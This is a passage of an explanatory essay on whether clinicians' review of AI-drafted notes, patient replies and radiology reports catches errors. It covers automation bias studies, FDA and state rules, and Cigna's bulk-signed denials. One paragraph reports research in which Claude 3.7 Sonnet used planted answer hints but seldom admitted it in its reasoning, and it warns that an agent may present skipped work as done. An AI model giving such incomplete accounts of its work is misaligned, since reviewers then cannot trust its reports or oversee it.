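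- Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the doctor had said aloud that an examination was impossible.

The signer would need different information to catch each of these. A doctor who remembers that the consultation was by phone should notice the invented examination. The halved dose looks like an ordinary prescription, so the doctor has to recall the exact words or go back to the recording. The recording doesn't help with the aspirin allergy, so the doctor would have to check the chart or ask the patient again.

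Some mistakes are easier to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that an AI scribe they used in Dutch turned the heart drug nebivolol into a line meaning "patient reports no fun". Errors this obvious probably do little harm and might even keep doctors alert.

The number of errors a study finds depends heavily on its standard for counting them. When Fox and colleagues changed only the reviewing model's instruction from strict to lenient, the share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital choosing a scribe should therefore be wary of comparing error rates from different studies.

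Doctors using a scribe in real clinics have also judged their own drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024, in which doctors assessed 356 drafts. They found that 18% left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained something the scribe had made up, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. About 32% had at least one problem. That is close to the 31.3% in the later audit, but the match may be a coincidence, since these doctors used their own standards and relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

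### Whether review catches the errors

A dispute in Ontario was about whether errors in an AI-drafted note matter if a doctor will review it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the province had approved AI scribe vendors even though evaluators found inaccuracies in the notes from most of them. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine of the 20 scribes fabricated information and suggested treatment that nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. According to JMIR, physicians objected that the audit did not consider their duty to review the notes.

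The objection is reasonable because a draft is not yet part of the record. But it assumes that review works, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. Anderson, a clinical informatics researcher, told The Hospitalist that there was no current research on the edited note that goes into the chart.

The closest evidence comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, cites a study in which human review of notes produced by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying such results directly to scribes, because a scribe interprets the conversation as well as transcribing it. Dictation errors also tend to be garbled words, which are easier to spot than a scribe's fluent errors.

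Omissions are a particular problem because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. Doctors do catch many of them. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts, drafts and final notes for 248 visits to a Melbourne hospital. The doctors added 18,140 words and deleted only 2,274. Of their 872 additions, 722 (83%) supplied information that was in the transcript but that the scribe had left out. The data can't show how many omissions the doctors missed.

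Sometimes the signer has no way to see an error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. Of the ten mistakes in translating what the patient said, one scribe reproduced eight and the other all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language hears the same wrong translation as the scribe, so the note matches what the doctor remembers.

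### Editing and time as signs of review

Since nobody routinely measures the errors left in signed notes, hospitals may be tempted to measure how much doctors edit the drafts instead. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual doctors.

The amount of editing doesn't prove whether a clinician read a note or checked its facts. The Davis doctors found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of the drafts they assessed, so a careful reader could reasonably leave many notes unchanged. Clinicians also edit for reasons other than accuracy. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who edited drafts to support billing, shorten them and protect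 themselves from legal claims. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out.

Some of that hedging is also good medical practice. Several clinicians complained that the scribe recorded possible diagnoses as firm ones, and a doctor who restores the word "possibly" protects the next doctor who reads the note as well as herself.

The time doctors spend on notes is slightly more reassuring. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that one of the two scribes tested, Nabla, reduced this time. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that doctors using Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds a note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a fall of 41 seconds, against a comparison figure of 18 seconds. Doctors who signed every draft unread would have saved far more. Those using Nabla still spent long enough on each note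 to read it properly, although the figure doesn't show how they divided the time between reading and writing.

Larger studies also found that scribes saved a modest amount of time. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group that co-led a study at five American institutions, reports that scribes reduced documentation time by 16 minutes a day, or 10%. A trial summarised in Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* found that they saved about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day with no loss of note quality.

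Some estimates of time saved count only part of the checking. The Melbourne researchers calculated that their scribe would save an average typist 7.1 hours over the 248 visits. They assumed, without timing the doctors, that each one read the draft once at 238 words a minute (about 45 seconds a note) and then typed the changes. The estimate includes no time for looking anything up in the transcript or the chart. Spending an extra 1 minute 45 seconds a note on that would eliminate the whole saving.

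### A reply to a patient message

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, and some record systems now use a language model to draft the replies. The clinician opens the patient's message, sees a suggested reply and either edits it or starts from a blank reply. The patient receives the final reply under the clinician's name.

Clinicians seem fairly willing to discard AI-drafted replies to patients. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 messages in 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227 messages, about a quarter of the total. One draft advised waiting until three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending a stool sample. The clinician told the patient to wait four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

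*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports a similar pattern. Use was low in live pilots, and clinicians edited nearly every draft they used. Time savings were inconsistent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes one study of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts took just as long to reply, sent longer messages and spent more time reading, apparently because they also had to read the drafts.

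It is hard to give an error rate for these drafts because many studies judge qualities such as clarity and empathy. Patients value these qualities, but a clear, warm reply can still contain wrong advice. The most obvious risk is that the model lacks relevant information. In *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality*, a study of drafts for primary care doctors, the model had access to a patient's medications but not to the notes from earlier visits.

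Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The model finds no conflict with her medications and drafts a friendly reply saying yes. But a note from last year records a bleeding stomach ulcer, which makes ibuprofen dangerous for her. The draft would look fine because the advice is good for most people. The clinician can catch the error only by remembering the patient or opening her chart, and opening the chart is much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

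### A radiology report

Older radiology software marks a suspicious spot on an image for a radiologist to examine and write up. Newer models process the whole image and draft many of the findings (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The radiologist who signs the report can compare the draft with the image, so they have everything the AI system had and often more, such as earlier scans.

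To confirm that an AI draft has missed nothing, the radiologist must look at the whole image, which is most of the work of reading it without a draft. The time saved should therefore come mainly from less typing and dictation. A radiologist who saves time by looking less is not doing what Medicare expects of someone who signs a resident's report.

Unedited AI reports have come close to radiologists' in some tests. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which readers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They recorded missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. A radiologist who signed the AI reports unread might have produced a record only slightly worse than usual. That would weaken the case for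 sign-off purely as a way to catch errors, though even a small difference matters over millions of X-rays.

Junior radiologists may write better reports by editing AI drafts than by starting from nothing. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, reports by juniors who worked from AI drafts scored 4.36 for quality, against 4.12 for those by juniors who started from nothing. A senior radiologist then reviewed, revised and finalised the reports before clinical use, so two people read each AI draft. A hospital that used AI drafts to replace its juniors could not assume the same result, because it would lose one of those readers.

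In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, a neuroradiologist with 25 years of experience took 42.9 minutes to report 30 brain scans without AI and 27.9 minutes with it, which is just under a minute per scan. The study tested only one expert on 30 old cases, too few to show whether reporting at that speed is safe.

### Decision software and independent review

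In American law, a clinician's ability to check software can decide whether the government checks it first. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016 the law has exempted software that supports clinical decisions if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
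3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations for one.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the FDA issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation but is not legally binding. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and required inputs, describe in plain language how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, and identify the data behind it. The output should also give relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown.

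In their 2026 presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras explain that urgent decisions increase automation bias because the clinician can't adequately consider other information. Their examples include software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this software. But if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it fails the fourth criterion and remains a device.

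The first of those programs fails the third criterion because it gives one answer instead of a list. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will overlook this when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This is practical, since adding bad options would not help anyone. But a doctor may find it easier to accept a single answer without thinking than to choose between several.

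The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a summary and suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's own written findings, but software that analyses the image to produce the findings is a device. First Read, Aidoc's tool for drafting chest X-ray reports, is of the second kind. In 2026 the FDA gave it a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but does not permit sale. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, the tool is designed to leave final approval with the radiologist.

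An AI scribe that only writes up what people said makes no recommendation, and vendors generally sell these scribes as documentation tools. If a scribe also proposed a diagnosis, it would start to look like decision software, and the four criteria would presumably matter.

The fourth criterion's weakness is that it concerns what the maker intends and what information the software provides, not whether clinicians review anything. A product could satisfy it even if every doctor who used it accepted its advice without reading it. North Carolina's engineering board places a comparable requirement on the engineer, who must be able to reproduce an AI tool's output without AI. The FDA's test applies to the manufacturer because the agency regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states.

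### What medical boards and state laws ask of the signer

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, adopted a position on AI in April 2024. Under this position, doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be able to give a reason other than that the software suggested it. Following one without such a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The position is advisory, so each state board decides whether to apply it.

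In principle this makes doctors answerable for following the software. But the federation also advises doctors who depart from an AI recommendation to document why, which gives a busy doctor a small reason to agree with the software.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical matters. The message must begin with a disclaimer that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, and so are messages that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

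The exemption resembles the one for published text in the EU's AI Act, but it is tighter because a qualified person has to read the message, and a company's editorial responsibility would not be enough. It is hard to prove that someone read it, because the law doesn't require a record of the review and clicking "send" on a draft looks the same whether or not the clinician read it. A clinic that dislikes the disclaimer can leave it off by sending every draft to a clinician first.

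Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's record, if they review every record the AI creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Civil penalties start at $5,000 for a negligent violation and rise to $25,000 for a knowing one, with a higher maximum for exploiting health information for gain. The AI provision covers diagnostic uses, so an AI scribe that only writes up a visit may fall outside it.

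### Denials signed in bulk

A requirement that a doctor sign can become a formality. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the insurer Cigna signed denials of payment. The system, called PXDX, was a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for particular diagnoses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

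One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it medically unnecessary in a letter signed by Cheryl Dopke, a medical director.

Dopke denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Reviewing them for five minutes each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

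Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to call it a way to reject claims without examining them, and that no one was denied care, since the reviews took place after treatment. The last point is true of the treatment under review, but a patient who receives a $350 bill may skip the next test. The claim about faster payment is hard to reconcile with Cigna's own documents. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list, it was already paying for all such tests without review. It added the test after estimating that this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

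Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims the company had a right to refuse. If the list was medically sound, having a doctor read each file might have changed few decisions, but in that case the signature only made it look as if a doctor had considered the case.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5% to do so. Rogin reported for PBS that, according to federal data for 2021, patients across the industry appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials. Van Terheyden was one of the few who persisted. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside doctor read his file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's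 letter had also referred to his records, so requiring someone to consult the file doesn't guarantee good judgment.

### Review, or only a name

California responded to concerns about automated denials with SB 1120, which since January 2025 has barred algorithms from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after reviewing the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law covers other software as well as AI, so it would apply to a simple matching list like Cigna's.

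On paper, SB 1120 requires more than a signature, since a doctor who clicks through 50 denials without opening a file has not reviewed anyone's history. Even before the law, California required insurers to make a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims. Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that it was hard to imagine a review lasting seconds meeting that standard. Maryland's insurance regulator similarly questioned whether doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output could comply with its law. The old rules arguably already prohibited bulk signing, yet Cigna had used its system for more than a decade.

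| Rule | What the clinician must do | Evidence the rule asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, residents' radiology reports | Review the image and the report | A statement by the senior radiologist |
| AB 3030 | Read and review the message, or include a disclaimer | None specified |
| SB 1188 | Review AI-created records and tell patients about the AI | Whatever the medical board's record standards require |
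| SB 1120 | Review the recommendation, history and circumstances | None specified for the individual review, but regulators may inspect the software |

Medicare's rule is the oldest of these and has the clearest record of enforcement, probably because payment depends on it. If the statement is missing, the government can reclaim its money without showing that a patient was harmed. A doctor can still make a false statement, but risks a much more serious charge than carelessness.

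The state laws are newer, and no widely reported case has yet tested how much reading counts as review under any of them. Action so far has relied on other law. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts patient summaries for hospital staff, over allegedly misleading claims about how rarely the software hallucinated. The case did not target the clinicians who used the drafts. Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in 2023, and in 2025 a judge allowed part of the case to proceed, but it concerns denials that predate SB 1120. SB 1120 also doesn't cover health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating them.

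Regulators could use workload and access records to enforce a duty to review. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly spreadsheet showing how many PXDX cases each had handled, and record systems can log when a clinician opens a chart. Such records can show that a doctor had no time to think carefully about a case, though they can't confirm that a doctor did so.

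## Why reviewers miss errors in machine drafts

A signer can open the file, spend enough time on a draft and still miss its errors. Psychologists began studying this problem in the early 1990s, partly with NASA funding, because cockpits were becoming more automated and pilots had to notice when the automation failed.

### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a machine less often or less closely because it is usually right. Checking less is sensible up to a point, since people don't re-add every column in a spreadsheet. It becomes complacency only when the machine's error rate and the stakes justify more checking than the reviewer does. Reviewers seldom know the error rate, so it is hard to set that threshold.

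Automation bias, or giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence supports, can cause two kinds of mistake. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, describes both:

- **Commission:** the person follows the machine's advice without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. A lawyer who leaves a draft's false quotation in a brief makes this mistake.
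- **Omission:** the person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not detect it. A doctor who signs a note from which the scribe dropped an allergy makes this one.

Complacency and bias overlap, because a reviewer who has stopped checking will make both mistakes. But a biased reviewer may still check closely. She may read the court's opinion, see that it doesn't seem to say what the draft claims, and decide that she must have misread it.

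### Two experiments in simulated cockpits

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants noticed the malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

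After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Consistency seems to make people complacent even when the machine is consistently mediocre. When monitoring was their only task, however, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. They became complacent when other work competed for their attention, as it does for a doctor who signs notes between patients.

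Skitka's first study, published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, compared people with and without a machine's help. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always right. The aid then missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

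| Average per person | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Only one person with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one. Participants underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed it against instruments they knew to be accurate. Asking reviewers whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check its output.

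Yet people with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. If they had reacted the same way at any error rate, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it was wrong about one time in five. This result is awkward for a profession that relies on sign-off, because a tool can improve work on average while leading people to miss errors they would have caught alone, and the better average does little for a client or patient harmed by one of those errors.

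### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied this problem in radiology in 2023. Sánchez (2026) describes their experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

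When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 19.8% right, the moderately experienced 24.8%, and even the very experienced only 45.5%. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead radiologists, but not how often it does so in a hospital, because 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, a much higher rate than in real products, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers.

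Radiologists make errors of omission too. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors, so these figures would not apply in a clinic either. Still, the readers seem to have treated the lack of a prompt as reassurance, although it meant only that the software had found nothing.

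### Trained doctors and a flawed chatbot

Training might protect people from a machine's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

Between 20 June and 15 August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, about 12 minutes a case. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the physicians had to list three possible diagnoses with the findings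 for and against each, choose the likeliest, and propose up to three next steps. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Error-free advice | Flawed advice | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

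These averages probably understate how much reading a wrong recommendation lowered a doctor's score. Only half the cases in the flawed set contained errors. If the averages cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the drop on the three with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so its errors can't have misled the rest.

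The trial is small, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The model's age is a lesser concern because the researchers planted the errors themselves and were studying how the doctors reacted. A bigger limitation, which Sánchez notes, is that every participant had taken the course. Doctors without it might have done worse, so the trial shows only that training did not remove the problem. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested one possible remedy on 72 trained physicians.

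### Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnosis, object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter also begins with a wrong idea of what the patient has. The Pakistani trial cannot settle this objection, because both groups had advice from ChatGPT and only its accuracy differed. The trial measured the harm done by wrong advice, so the word "automation" in its title somewhat overstates what it tested.

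To test whether doctors miss more errors when they think a machine wrote the advice, researchers could give the six cases to four groups. Two groups would see advice labelled as ChatGPT's, correct for one group and flawed for the other. The other two would see the same advice labelled as a senior colleague's. The effect specific to machines would be the drop in score caused by flawed advice under the ChatGPT label minus the drop under the colleague's label. If flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points under both labels, the ChatGPT label would have made no difference.

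A fifth group should get no advice, so that researchers can separate the effects of good and bad advice. The physicians in the trial's control group had good advice from ChatGPT, so the 14-point gap combines any benefit from good advice with any harm from bad advice.

An experiment that Sánchez describes comes close to the comparison of labels. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. That supports the objection, but it shouldn't reassure signers, because they miss the errors either way. It also suggests that countersigning a junior's work was never as safe as people assumed.

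### Whether doctors learn from the results

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether reviewers can learn from experience that a tool doesn't work. They studied 223 physicians, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. The labels were worthless in both experiments, and the drug was also worthless in the second.

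| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| True effectiveness for everyone | 50 | 0 |

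The physicians' decisions helped hide the error. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At those rates, roughly 19 of the "highly sensitive" patients recover and 14 of the others do, so the labels look right even though the drug works equally well for everyone. In the second experiment, the drug was useless, but a physician could discover this only by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. On average, physicians left just six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

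The same thing could happen in a clinic. If a doctor orders fewer tests for patients the software rates as low-risk, the doctor will find less disease among them, and the software will appear to have been right.

Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to real decisions. They recruited people through an online survey platform, where participants reported their own profession. They gave the physicians no patient histories and did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. A doctor with only a label to go on has some reason to use it. But 30 patients of each type is a fair amount of evidence, and most of the physicians didn't use that evidence to correct the labels. In the first experiment, the physicians' stated views of the AI's reliability made no measurable difference to whom they treated, which fits with what Skitka found.

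### Lawyers, engineers and peer reviewers

Few comparable experiments exist outside medicine. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues comes fairly close. Law students completed legal tasks with a general reasoning model, a legal research tool or no AI. They generally did better work with AI, but those using the general model handed in more invented material. Those using the legal tool handed in about as much as students working alone. The researchers did not plant errors, so they could not measure what share the students caught.

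The most useful evidence on peer reviewers predates AI drafting. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues sent BMJ reviewers a paper with eight planted weaknesses. On average, the reviewers commented on two. Machine-written papers therefore enter a review process that already missed many errors. The experts who gave high scores to a SODA submission with empty proofs may have been missing errors the way referees often do.

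Engineers have checked machine output for decades, but the classic experiments on such checking simulate cockpits and control rooms, where an operator has seconds to react, while an engineer reviewing a drawing has days. Programming is perhaps a better comparison. In 2023 Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford found that people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

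We can't use court records to estimate what share of errors lawyers catch. The records include many lawyers who missed invented cases, but only where somebody else noticed.

### Ignoring good advice

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

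Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts, fixed on their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations. Sánchez adds that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so doctors find it hard to tell when to accept the AI's advice. If that is right, the same doctor could easily follow bad advice in one case and reject good advice in another. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would make them less likely to follow bad advice but more likely to reject good advice.

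False alarms give people a better reason to ignore warnings. Sánchez cites an independent test of a sepsis warning model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. About 88% of the model's alerts were false, and it still missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who ignores one of these alerts will usually be right, and so may ignore a correct one too.

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied a virtual urgent care clinic run by the Cedars-Sinai hospital group in Los Angeles, where an AI system questions patients and makes recommendations before they see a physician. Reviewers rated the AI's advice better than the physicians' more often than the reverse, according to HealthDay (2025). The system was especially good at spotting urinary infections that might resist antibiotics and suggesting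 a culture before treatment.

The doctors may never have opened the AI's recommendations, so we can't conclude that they overruled better advice. Joshua Pevnick, one of the study's senior authors, also says in Health Tech World's *AI could aid physician decisions during virtual urgent care* that physicians were better at drawing out a complete history. The study does show that giving doctors access to good advice does not ensure that it reaches the patient.

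### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

As AI drafts improve, reviewers encounter fewer errors and become more likely to miss each one. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

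Checking also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. If each citation takes five minutes to check and one in 50 is wrong, a reviewer who catches every error finds one about every four hours. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she finds one about every 83 hours, and she may well conclude after the first week that she is wasting her time.

Making errors rarer still reduces the number of bad drafts that get through review. If people reviewed drafts as Wolfe's participants searched images, they would miss 35 bad drafts out of 1,000 when half contained errors, and three when 1% did. But an office that used the more accurate tool to produce 12 times as many drafts would let through about as many bad ones as before. A signature would also be a weaker check when errors are rare, since reviewers would catch 70% of the bad drafts instead of 93%.

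Errors in today's drafts are not always rare. If 31.3% of a doctor's AI-drafted notes contained an error, as in Fox and colleagues' audit of scribes, and errors fell independently, the chance of 20 clean notes in a row would be about one in 1,800. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in her last 20 notes should probably doubt her reading before assuming the software made no errors. But doctors read notes sentence by sentence, and errors are already rare at that level, because nearly every sentence may be right even in a note that contains an error.

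An AI's own account of how it did the work can leave out the important part, so a reviewer can't safely save time by relying on it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time. That figure should not be applied to the newer models that have replaced it. Reviewers still face the same difficulty, though, because if an AI agent skips a calculation and describes the result as though it had done it, nothing in the draft looks odd. To find out, the reviewer has to repeat the calculation or ask for the underlying files.

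### Results in working clinics

Nearly all the alarming figures on wrong advice come from test cases that researchers had loaded with errors. Results from working clinics are less alarming. The largest trial that Sánchez reviews is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%.

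More importantly for omission errors, cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not become more common. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If the Swedish radiologists had overlooked unmarked cancers as often as the readers in the eye-tracking study did, without finding others to compensate, the number with AI support should have been higher. They may still have missed some cancers they would have caught alone, as Skitka's students missed events, but the patients as a group did no worse.

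MASAI tested one AI system in one national programme. Mammograms are also a favourable case because a radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the spot. Checking what a cited case held takes much longer, so there is less reason to expect lawyers' reviews of AI-drafted briefs to turn out as well.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill

A signer also needs enough skill to recognize an error. The best-known evidence that AI might erode this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

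In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, those in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

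A change in the patients doesn't obviously explain the fall. Men, who are more likely to have adenomas, made up a larger share of the patients afterwards, and the result held after the researchers adjusted for sex and age. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination, the kind that matter most, hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after, so the doctors may have been missing mostly less dangerous growths.

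Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, offers other explanations in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He points out that the number of colonoscopies in the data rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

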